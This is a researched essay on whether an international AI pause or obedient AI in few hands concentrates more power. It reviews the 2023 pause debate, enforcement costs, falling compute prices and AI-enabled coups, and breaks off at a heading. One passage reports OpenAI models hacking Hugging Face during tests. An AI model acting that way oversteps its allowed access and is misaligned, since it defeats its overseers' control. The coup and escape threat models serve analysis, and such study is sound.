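# Do Global AI Restrictions or Controllable AI in Few Hands Concentrate More Power?

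## The two dangers and where the dispute began

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate power in two ways. Governments might agree to limit it by treaty. The treaty would need inspectors who can enter data centers, officials who track chips, and enforcers who can punish companies or countries that cheat, and these people would hold their authority for as long as the limit lasts. Alternatively, governments might leave development alone, and engineers might build AI that reliably does what its owner wants. The owner could then do a great deal without persuading anyone to help. The dispute is over which outcome leaves more power in fewer hands.

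The dispute is sharpest among people who expect AI to be obedient. To someone who expects AI to escape human control altogether, who owns it matters much less. If AI does obey, a treaty has less danger to avert, so its political drawbacks matter more. But obedient AI also gives power to whoever commands it, so going without a treaty has political drawbacks too.

### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In March 2023 that meant GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI, but much stronger systems now exist. Developers train such a system by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, to improve its outputs. Training and running a large model both take compute, meaning chips and computing time. Engineers measure compute in FLOP (arithmetic operations) or in H100-equivalents, where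 one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

A trained model is in effect a very large file. A company can keep the file on its own machines and sell access, which also lets it cut customers off. If it publishes the file instead, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and modify it, and the company cannot withdraw it.

Controllability is the degree to which an AI system reliably does what those in charge of it want, and "steerable" means the same as "controllable". The controller is the person or group whose instructions the system ultimately follows, who may not be the user. A customer may type a request into a chatbot whose maker has already ruled out certain answers, and a government may have pressured the maker. Misaligned AI pursues aims that its controllers did not intend. These definitions don't depend on whether the controllers'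 aims are good, so a system that carried out a dictator's orders exactly would be perfectly controllable.

A global restriction is a binding international limit on developing frontier AI, whether a temporary pause, a ban or a cap on the rate of progress. In October 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander described the usual design in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Participating governments would ban models trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would enforce the ban on their own companies by monitoring high-performance chips, and on other countries by refusing to export those chips and applying the kind of diplomatic pressure already used to support nuclear nonproliferation. Smaller models would stay legal, perhaps regulated by an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration.

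All this works because frontier AI still needs enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, but it may not work forever. As training methods get more efficient and ordinary computers get faster, a rule that now covers only giant facilities might have to cover laptops decades from now. Alexander thought governments would then have to restrict weaker and weaker computers or let the technology go ahead.

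### Four things people mean by concentration

Power is concentrated when a small group can decide matters for many others, who can no longer refuse, replace or restrain it. Nearly everyone in the dispute opposes this, but they have different small groups in mind, and a measure that weakens one group may strengthen another.

Sometimes the group is a few companies that dominate a market. Customers have no alternatives and would-be rivals cannot afford the compute, but courts and legislatures still have authority over the companies. An unregulated race can lead to this outcome, and so can a licensing law if only the richest developers can afford the legal and audit costs.

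A government dominating its own citizens is a separate danger, and a competitive market does not protect against it. If a country had a dozen rival AI companies, its police could still use products from all of them.

One state could also dominate others because it has the best AI or decides who may buy chips, though its own citizens may remain quite free. Voters in a country that helps run the inspectorate could reasonably judge the same treaty differently from voters in a country that is only inspected.

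Any of these forms of domination becomes locked in once it is very hard or impossible to reverse. A rule can last a long time without becoming locked in. Alexander's example was California, which he said has effectively managed to ban building houses without a police state to enforce the ban. Californians who dislike the result can still vote to change it. An indefinite pause has no fixed end date, but it need not last forever. Whether it amounts to lock-in depends on who can end it and whether the people living under it can replace those decision-makers.

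### 2023: a letter, a debate and an essay

The dispute goes back to an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter drew 31,810 signatures.

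Both dangers are already present in that letter, although it warns of only one. It objects to leaving decisions about the fate of civilization to "unelected tech leaders", which is a complaint about private power. But its remedies include new regulatory authorities and the tracking of large pools of computing capability, which would put power in public hands.

That September Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited essays on the subject for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects them. The participants all thought AI dangerous, yet the organizers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, as Astral Codex Ten recounted. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving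 during a pause, so progress would jump when it ended, an effect known as compute overhang. The most careful companies would also be the most likely to comply, and would lose their lead. Some participants preferred to save a pause until just before AI became dangerous. David Manheim wanted one that lasted until a regulator was in place, Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, and Nora Belrose wanted no pause.

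Mostly the skeptics raised the issue of power. Belrose held that an effective treaty would involve some degree of global tyranny. Matthew Barnett feared that a pause would drag on and need ever harsher international pressure to sustain it. Quintin Pope argued that AI centralizes power by default, with or without regulation. So Pope himself raised the worry about obedient AI in few hands, and it did not begin as a reply from the pause camp. He was about to write an essay with Belrose called "AI is easy to control".

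The essay was out by 1 December 2023, on a website the pair named AI Optimists. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes them putting the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". Their central reason was that developers can read and change every weight in a neural network, which nobody can do to a brain. Gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts all the weights to improve performance, should therefore remove a secret plot against people, since the circuitry behind it could do more useful work. Researchers can also reset a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

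Pope and Belrose also argued that even if AI comes to think too fast for people to supervise directly, instilling human values in it would still be easy, because values have to be simple enough for children to learn within a few years. Each generation of controllable AI would then help to control the next. Mikhail Samin (2023) quoted this argument in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* in order to attack it.

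They also took the unusual view that jailbreaking, or prompting a chatbot to break its maker's rules, is another method of controlling AI. In a comment under Byrnes's reply, Sam Marks agreed that the attacker had succeeded, but objected that the developer had wanted a model that never misbehaved and had failed to make one. On either account the model obeys somebody, and the question of power depends on whom it obeys.

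Byrnes mainly objected that even if there were an easy technical solution, some people would still build AI with strong aims of its own, out of ambition, ideology or curiosity. He did not think anyone who considered the matter carefully could put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover as low as 1%. He also thought the essay applied only to AI trained much like the language models of the time. Belrose disagreed, replying that her arguments held wherever developers can directly optimize a system's internals. Samin objected that success in controlling systems weaker than people is poor evidence about far stronger ones. This seems a fair but limited point. The 1% estimate was a judgment that relied on extrapolating from the models of 2023.

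The size of the extinction risk still matters a lot in the argument about power. Suppose a pause would halve that risk. If the risk is 1%, the pause would lower it by half a percentage point, and an equal rise in the chance of permanent tyranny would cancel the gain for someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, in which case the same pause would lower it by ten points. Manheim concluded from the September debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions like these more than about values.

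### Why the question is live in late 2026

Proposals to restrict AI have since reached legislatures. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, which Democrats take over in January.

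*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three less drastic bills that were under consideration by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal body limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities. These national measures would not bind other countries, but they would give one government many of the powers and institutions that a global restriction requires.

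Public campaigns have gone further than the bills. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in September 2025, has 134,015 signatures. Its signers want to prohibit building superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. This would be an indefinite pause because it has no end date.

Few companies work at the frontier of AI. Representative Scott Franklin, who in July co-sponsored an earlier version of one of the three bills, said it focused only on "the handful of companies" doing the most advanced work, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs one of those companies, OpenAI, has also expressed worry about a few powerful players controlling AI, according to TechRadar's *'The right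 approach is for people to deeply control the future'* (2026).

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but also that superintelligence needs limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the laboratories to agree on those limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement would restrain some of the competition they count on to prevent a concentration of power.

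### Comparing what is actually on offer

Neither a perfect treaty nor perfectly free competition is available, and either side can easily win the argument by comparing the ideal form of its own option with the likely form of the other.

Anton Leicht, who opposes pauses, gives the most useful warning about the treaty route in *Press Play To Continue* (2026). He argues that a coalition large enough to get a pause through Congress would consist mostly of people worried about jobs, the environment, wealth and big technology companies, and that those who care about catastrophic risk would lose the fights over details. Politicians facing an election would pass the domestic moratorium first and leave the treaty, the hardest part, for later. Compute, money and talent would then move abroad, and a single country that stayed out could become the next center of frontier AI development. Alexander, who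 was more open to a short pause, also thought that global treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or because they don't work, so he called the fear of world dictatorship silly.

If so, the most likely bad treaty is one that some states evade, and it would shift power from the states that comply to those that don't. A world government would be a less likely danger. Proposals such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, which aim for a treaty that spreads power, must also be judged by how real governments would run them.

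Leicht is glad that several private companies lead the field, rather than a government or a monopolist, because companies that compete for staff and customers keep some check on one another. But he also calls the present path highly volatile. Even without a treaty, a run of failed investments could leave fewer competitors. The government also already has some control over the companies. One of the three bills, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues describe this as in effect formalizing what the Trump administration already does. The realistic alternative to a treaty is therefore a handful of companies under a government that already has a say in what they release.

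## The case that worldwide restrictions concentrate power

A ban on building frontier AI works only if someone can stop people from breaking it. Critics of a global restriction mainly object to how much power the enforcer would need. They also argue that the enforcer's authority would have to cover more people every year, that anyone exempt from the ban would gain an advantage over everyone else, and that lifting the ban could be as dangerous as keeping it. Some of these arguments are stronger than others, and some conflict with each other.

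### Enforcement

Nora Belrose opposes a global pause for two reasons, and thinks either would be enough. First, she thinks governments are unlikely ever to establish one that does what its advocates want. Second, if they did, she thinks the global institutions enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny so much that the pause would do more harm than good. She considers permanent global tyranny an existential catastrophe, like extinction.

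Belrose doubts that worldwide restrictions are feasible because a country that refused to sign an agreement, or signed and cheated, could expect enormous economic and military gains. She thinks the international ban on chemical weapons is a weak precedent because AI would be much more useful than poison gas.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) disputes this. It argues that the outcome depends mainly on how much harm governments think losing control of superintelligence would do. If they expect enough harm, a mutual moratorium serves their own interests and nobody has to force them into it. The paper argues that the perceived harm is rising, and cites polling in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It also reports the other side's favorite counterexample, which is that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a superintelligence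 roadmap with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. If the paper is right, a treaty would need less coercion between states than Belrose expects, but governments that wanted it would still have to police their own companies and citizens.

One of Belrose's two grounds also weakens the other. Someone who is nearly certain that no global pause will happen has little reason to worry about the tyranny that would enforce it, so the tyranny argument is a problem mostly for people who think a treaty could work.

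Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) gives the detailed version of that argument. Barnett considered legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. He put the chance of such restrictions at 10% to 50%. He argued, mostly with arithmetic, that governments would plausibly have to build a global police state to keep them in place for more than a few decades.

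The argument starts from the human brain, which runs on 12 watts. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had estimated how much computation a brain performs, and Barnett inferred from the median estimate that engineers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. (A brain doing 10^15 operations a second would perform that many in a billion seconds, or about 30 years.) In 2023, 10^24 FLOP cost around $1 million. Nobody knew how to train human-level AI for that sum, but the brain suggests that it is possible, and many companies and rich individuals could afford it.

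Since 1945, the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years. Suppose an international ban makes hardware 1000% more expensive, which is about a tenfold rise. It would take about 3.3 halvings to undo that rise, or a little under seven years at two years per halving and ten years at three. Hardware would then cost what it did before the ban, and governments would have to find some other way of keeping it scarce.

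Better algorithms would shorten the time that restrictions could keep training expensive. Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that in computer vision, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months, though the uncertainty was wide. If the same held for AI in general and hardware prices halved every two and a half years, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance would halve about every seven months. At that rate, a tenfold increase in cost would be cancelled out in about two years. Algorithms are harder to control than chips, which inspectors can count, because they improve through small experiments and published papers. Barnett thinks governments would need to monitor researchers worldwide and suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech to stop that progress.

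Governments would also have to restrain each other. Barnett thought a country that ignored the restrictions might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though the reward for defecting is far smaller. He therefore expected a lasting pause to need something like a world government, and possibly wars against countries that refused to join it.

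Barnett illustrates where this might end with a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that streams constantly to monitoring stations. Barnett adds that the damage could outlast the pause. Decades after reunification, East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do, and habits formed under global surveillance might linger similarly.

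The calculation assumes that chip designers keep improving their products at the old pace while governments deliberately shrink their market, which is doubtful. It also describes a distant stage of the pause. If only hardware got cheaper, halving in price every two and a half years, Barnett's $1 million training run would cost about $60,000 after ten years and about $4,000 after twenty. Ordinary people could afford it only around then, and only if somebody had discovered how to do it with so little compute. Until then, inspectors need to watch large buildings, which is a much smaller job than watching everyone.

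Barnett admitted that his conclusion was uncertain and depended on how well humanity can coordinate. He did not accuse pause advocates of wanting a police state, and he agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. But in 2023 he thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract to meet that standard.

The evidence has changed since 2023. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) describes how researchers grew more worried after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training. Others replied that the hack revealed more about the artificial tests the models were in than about the models' aims. Still, someone who accepted Barnett's reasoning in 2023 could accept more enforcement now without changing their view of police states.

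### Can a pause stay short?

An obvious reply to Barnett is that restrictions could have an end date. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the example of American and Chinese projects that are nearly tied as dangerous AI comes within reach. The two countries could suspend large training runs for a finite period, and inspectors might check that the biggest AI centers were idle. This would take a few inspectors at a few sites for a limited time, without requiring anyone to wear a surveillance collar.

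Barnett doubts that the end date would hold. He points to Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. He thinks an AI ban could be extended for decades if companies must first prove that a system is safe and the main worry is that it might be hiding its intentions, because they may have no way to prove otherwise. People who want to keep the ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, could also take it over.

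Bostrom suggests that governments might put off launching superintelligence indefinitely through simple procrastination, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps waiting one more minute. The people with the most influence over the date might also always be neither very old nor very sick, and able to wait without much harm to themselves. Competition among many rivals would probably end the delay, but an international body with broad discretion over timing would have no rivals.

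*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation between an advocate of a pause and antra, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs. The advocate heard from antra that politics would make unpausing "virtually impossible", because everyone threatened by economic disruption would join the campaign and professional politicians would discard the advocates' careful plans at the decisive moment. The advocate replied that a slowdown could have good incentives if people worked out the details well in advance, but came away warier of pausing. This casual conversation doesn't prove what governments would do, but it fits Leicht's prediction that people worried about catastrophe would be a minority in any coalition able to pass a pause.

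The bigger weakness in the end-date reply is that many advocates don't want an end date. Some say openly that a realistic pause would last until there was global agreement to lift it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, argues that its plan requires a halt lasting decades. Governments could phase in the halt, starting with less burdensome measures, but those phases don't determine when it would end. Barnett's argument therefore applies to the institute's proposal, but mostly not to Bostrom's short suspension.

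Advocates of a long halt know about the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues that racing to superintelligence is likely to go very wrong, lists avoiding lock-in and authoritarianism among its research questions. Another is how little intervention in other countries, such as AI-enabled surveillance, would be enough to keep the world stable. Listing these as open questions is honest, but it offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to support the halt now.

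### Why the regulator's reach might grow

The economist Robin Hanson argued in September 2026 that a treaty covering only a few giant companies could not stay that narrow. He estimated that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions had fallen about tenfold a year over the previous four years, though the true figure could be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold. More countries, companies and other organizations can therefore afford powerful AI each year, and a regulator would have to supervise all of them to keep AI of a given power under the same control.

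Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, reach a result close to Hanson's in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

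To see what these rates would mean for a regulator, suppose a dangerous task requires $1 million worth of computing when the treaty takes effect. Many companies and some rich individuals could already afford to try it, but most people could not.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Hanson's low figure) | $333,000 | $111,000 | $37,000 |
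| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, older scores) | $213,000 | $45,000 | $9,600 |
| 10-fold (Hanson's main estimate) | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | $77,000 | $5,900 | $460 |
| 30-fold (Hanson's high figure) | $33,000 | $1,100 | $37 |

At Hanson's main estimate, the task would be within reach of an ordinary household in three years. The difference between tenfold and 13-fold barely affects this conclusion. Even at the slowest rate in the table, small businesses could soon do the task, and the regulator would have to account for them.

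Several problems limit the table's use as a forecast. The benchmark figures measure the cost of running a model, while the usual treaty design limits training. Some of the fall may reflect pricing, since Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors arrive. Estimates also vary widely with the method and the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. Finally, much of the fall came from companies freely developing and releasing more efficient models, which a strict treaty would slow down, so Hanson's trend may not hold under one.

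Hanson considers a solution in which governments regulate only the most powerful AI at any given time and relax the rules for weaker systems as the frontier advances. That makes sense if the strongest systems can keep the weaker ones in check. But if the treaty stops the frontier from advancing, systems at the limit stay regulated while more companies become able to build them. Suppose five companies can reach the limit in the year it takes effect and, as costs fall, sixty eventually can. The regulator then has to monitor all sixty.

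Hanson also expects restrictions to expand because regulatory agencies tend to widen their scope even when technology and public opinion don't change, and because no clear line separates AI from other software. Systems that help people do things in powerful ways could include most programs. Even a regime that managed who built powerful AI without limiting it much would soon need authority over many nations, and global regulators have so far had little power to compel anyone. Hanson accepts that a bad enough danger can justify unreliable and damaging regulation, but doubts that the danger from AI is bad and pressing enough.

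The usual reply is that controlling chips is much narrower than controlling software. Large data centers are few and easy to spot, and governments have controlled nuclear material without setting up a world government. This reply seems right about the present. The treaty Scott Alexander described would affect a handful of companies and leave everyone else free to use and improve smaller models.

But it would also let smaller models keep catching up. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A treaty that accepts this and restricts only new advances beyond some line can't also keep today's abilities from most people. If governments decided that some existing ability was too dangerous to spread, they would have to extend the restrictions to home computers.

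Some advocates would restrict more than chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal also restricts research, which the institute defends by arguing that a less burdensome plan would not prevent superintelligence. This is close to Barnett's prediction that a long pause would need control over ideas as well as hardware. The reply that a chip regime is narrow works for proposals limited to chips, but not for the institute's.

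### Exempt agencies, approval panels and established companies

The people who write a restriction can also exempt themselves from it. Bostrom worries that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work out of civilian companies and into the military. He expects this would bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent work on keeping AI aligned with human aims. He also thinks it would raise the risk of an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by using AI in place of human supporters. Such a pause would widen the capability gap between the AI available to insiders or governments and the AI available to everyone else, because the security services would get new models while the public was limited to old ones.

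This objection applies most strongly to a single government acting alone. Bostrom thinks that an international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid some of the danger of militarization and coups, because no national program would be exempt. But with nowhere left for development to continue, the ban would be more likely to become permanent, and the enforcement regime might move toward global totalitarianism. If enforcement were loose, development would continue in secret programs and in the least cooperative countries.

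A ban without exemptions also requires inspectors to enter military data centers, the places governments will be least willing to open. Negotiators seem quite likely to give up these inspections to get the rest of the treaty signed. If so, the treaty could look global but leave each government's own program running.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead by slowing down to take extra precautions. No government needs new powers for that, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leaders are only a few months ahead, so the pause would be short.

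In his 2023 essay for the pause debate, Quintin Pope worried about a quieter form of control. He imagined a panel that had to approve every new use of AI and could reject an application because its purpose seemed inappropriate or because the applicant had given too little thought to human jobs. The members could veto anything they disliked, and every political faction would want to control the panel. Pope added that the panel would have a strong interest in nobody ever agreeing that the alignment problem had been solved, because its authority would depend on the danger.

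Pope compared this with giving the government, in the early days of computer networks, the power to cut off any individual computer. That power might have seemed minor at first, but it would have become a formidable means of censorship once everyone depended on the internet. His remedy was to let panels rule only on specific safety concerns, defined as narrowly as possible and judged by objective measures. This answers a good part of his own objection, because a panel that can only ask whether a model helps people make pathogens is much less worth capturing than one that can ask whether a use is appropriate. But somebody still has to choose the measures, and safety is hard to reduce to a few objective tests.

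Pope did not think that regulation always centralizes power. He considered it very likely that a pause binding all the leading laboratories equally would reduce centralization, because other developers could catch up. If a pause bound only half of them, he thought the other half would pull further ahead and centralization would probably increase. More tentatively, he guessed that slower hardware progress would also reduce centralization, since big organizations benefit most from more compute. He thought AI regulation might reduce centralization on average, because countries that are behind would probably regulate less strictly. He noted China as an exception because it was optimistic about AI, already advanced, and authoritarian.

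This is a considerable concession from a leading skeptic, and it contradicts the common assumption that any pause protects the companies already ahead. But a pause that lets twenty more developers reach the frontier also gives inspectors twenty more developers to monitor, even as it weakens the leaders. Pope's equalizing effect and Hanson's growing scope are largely the same process, and people will judge it differently depending on whether they fear the companies or the inspectors more.

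A lawsuit now raises the question of whether established companies want a slowdown for their own benefit. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the other companies' leaders had publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say the companies thereby agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would break antitrust law and reduce the value of a subscription.

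These are allegations, and praising an essay in public doesn't clearly show that executives made a deal. Amodei had himself raised the antitrust problem, and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between companies or at least enabled them. But whether or not the allegations are proven, if all the leading companies slow down together, none of them loses customers to the others and each can spend less on competing, so critics of a slowdown have reason to ask who gains from it.

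The plaintiffs, however, do not oppose regulation. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs are therefore objecting to companies running the slowdown, and if anything their case favors a public restriction over a private one.

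### When the ban ends

Belrose also worried about what would happen when governments lifted a pause. Most proposals in 2023 would have stopped the training of large models but not research on chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster for the same money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times faster after twenty years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all that improvement immediately. Belrose feared a sudden jump in which one AI or a handful became far more capable than everything else and gained immense power.

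Newer figures make the hardware trend look steeper. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. The chips are roughly nine years apart, which implies that cost-effectiveness doubled about every 21 months. Ten years at that pace would improve it about 55-fold. But this estimate compares only two chips, and Nvidia made these gains while demand for AI was soaring. A pause would remove some of that demand.

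Cheaper chips don't concentrate power by themselves, because everyone can buy them. Belrose's argument also depends on whoever restarts AI development first gaining a lead that nobody else can close. That is plausible if a few companies or governments already own the largest data centers when the ban ends, and if AI then improves so quickly that a month's head start is decisive. It is less plausible if the ban ends on an announced date and many developers are ready to begin. Belrose wrote of power passing to the AIs, but if she is right that AI is easy to control, power would pass to the people in charge of them.

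Some power could shift even before the ban ended. Belrose pointed out that existing models do better when they can try many ideas and check their own work, which takes more computation. As chips improved, the owners of large data centers could get steadily better results from models the ban allowed.

Governments could lift the pause gradually to avoid a jump. Belrose agreed that this would help, but only partly, because the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without the pause. She also doubted that governments would follow a careful schedule once the issue had become a political fight. Barnett thought governments might foresee the jump and refuse to lift the pause at all, which would make the overhang one more reason for a temporary pause to become permanent.

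The effect is small for a short pause. At Belrose's rate, a dollar would buy about 15% more after six months and about 74% more after two years. To limit the effect of a long pause, governments could also restrict hardware and algorithms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, want it to cover the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms, according to Bostrom. Less progress would then build up to be released suddenly, but inspectors would have to supervise chip designers and computer scientists as well as data centers for as long as the ban lasted.

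## The case that controllable AI gives power to whoever commands it

Quintin Pope expected AI to be easy to control, but his essay for the 2023 pause debate is largely a warning that AI centralizes power by default. He argued that this is partly because AI is easier to control than people are and partly because the rich can afford to build more of it. His argument assumes that AI will be controllable, so showing that it is controllable doesn't answer the warning.

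### Why AI is easier to control than people

People control each other partly through what they say and show, including offers, threats, arguments and appeals to emotion. Pope pointed out that the equivalent for AI, prompting, is much more powerful. Whoever runs an AI system decides everything it sees, and can try many versions of a message while hiding the failed attempts from it. They can also lie to it or threaten it without consequences.

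Teaching is another way people control each other. But a parent or a school shapes only a small part of a child's experience, and can't be sure what the child will take from it. An AI developer chooses all the training data, sets the reward for each action, and can test the trained model in millions of situations. Developers can also change a model's internal workings directly. Pope's example of the closest people usually come to this with each other is getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable.

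He expected control over AI to improve much faster than control over people, because the research is cheaper and a successful method can be reused many times. Spending $50 million to control one person perfectly would be a poor investment, but a company that spent the same amount on an AI system could copy the result as often as it liked.

A commenter objected that an AI as capable as a person could use the same methods on itself, and might escape its controllers sooner than a person would. Pope agreed that AI would be better than people at controlling AI, but thought this would promote centralization too. He was extrapolating from GPT-4 and its predecessors, so tests of how well newer models obey are better evidence on this point than his argument.

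Pope also expected a handful of large organizations to keep building the best models because of the expense. Models improve when developers make them bigger, train them for longer or let them use more compute, all of which takes a lot of money. OpenAI, for example, stopped being a pure nonprofit so that it could raise enough investment.

Pope also took seriously a counterargument from the writer Noah Smith. Running a model costs far less than training it, so once a model has a skill, many people can use it cheaply, and employing scarce experts becomes less of an advantage. Pope thought this would be one of the most significant limits on centralization, so he considered it especially risky for regulation to create lasting inequalities in who may use the best AI.

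Cheap access to AI wouldn't make everyone equal, however. Each person now has only one brain, so a billionaire who wants more thinking done has to hire people with wills of their own. Pope expected AI to let governments, companies and rich individuals buy extremely loyal intelligence instead. A citizen with one AI assistant would still be weak compared with a ministry that ran a million of them. He thought GPT-4 was already good enough to search people's messages for signs of dissent, and that the main remaining obstacles were collecting so many messages and building the infrastructure to process them. He also thought societies probably don't recover from centralization beyond a certain level.

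### The power to refuse

A ruler can't personally police a country, collect its taxes and keep its power stations running. Other people have to do the work, and they can refuse, delay, leak or quit. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this dependence spreads power through society even under a dictatorship. If AI systems and robots could do all the work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's consent. Strikes and civil disobedience might stop working, and the ruler could eventually replace even the people who had supported the coup.

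Human soldiers are an imperfect safeguard against coups. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. A minority of the army can therefore carry out a successful coup if the other soldiers wrongly believe that most of their colleagues support it. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, when no one could automate an army.

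Mature democracies rarely have military coups, though, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even a leader who controls the army may need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because people throughout society were so dissatisfied with how it ran the country. He suggested that such a government, with sufficiently powerful AI, might be able to replace the people who stopped cooperating.

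Research on protest movements supports the view that refusal matters. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. It found that 53% of the major nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. One explanation the paper gives is that soldiers, police and officials are more likely to change sides when protesters are unarmed. This doesn't prove that defections decide the outcome, since soldiers may also abandon a government because it is already losing. Many nonviolent campaigns also failed or won only part of what they wanted, even though soldiers could have refused orders. But replacing soldiers and police with obedient machines would remove one of the main ways unarmed people have beaten armed governments.

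AI revenue could also make a government less financially dependent on its citizens. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable than governments that have to tax their people. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would similarly have less financial reason to care whether its citizens prospered.

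The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the advanced economies built their welfare states to prevent revolution after industrialization. In his view, capable AI and humanoid robots would end the mutual dependence between the owners of capital and everyone else. Elites would then have reason to undo reforms like public education, and no reason to support a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

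The comparison with oil could overstate the risk or understate it. Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Rich democracies might keep control of AI revenue in the same way. But oil states still need to pay people to serve as soldiers. A government with AI revenue and AI soldiers would depend on its citizens even less.

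### How AI could help a small group seize power

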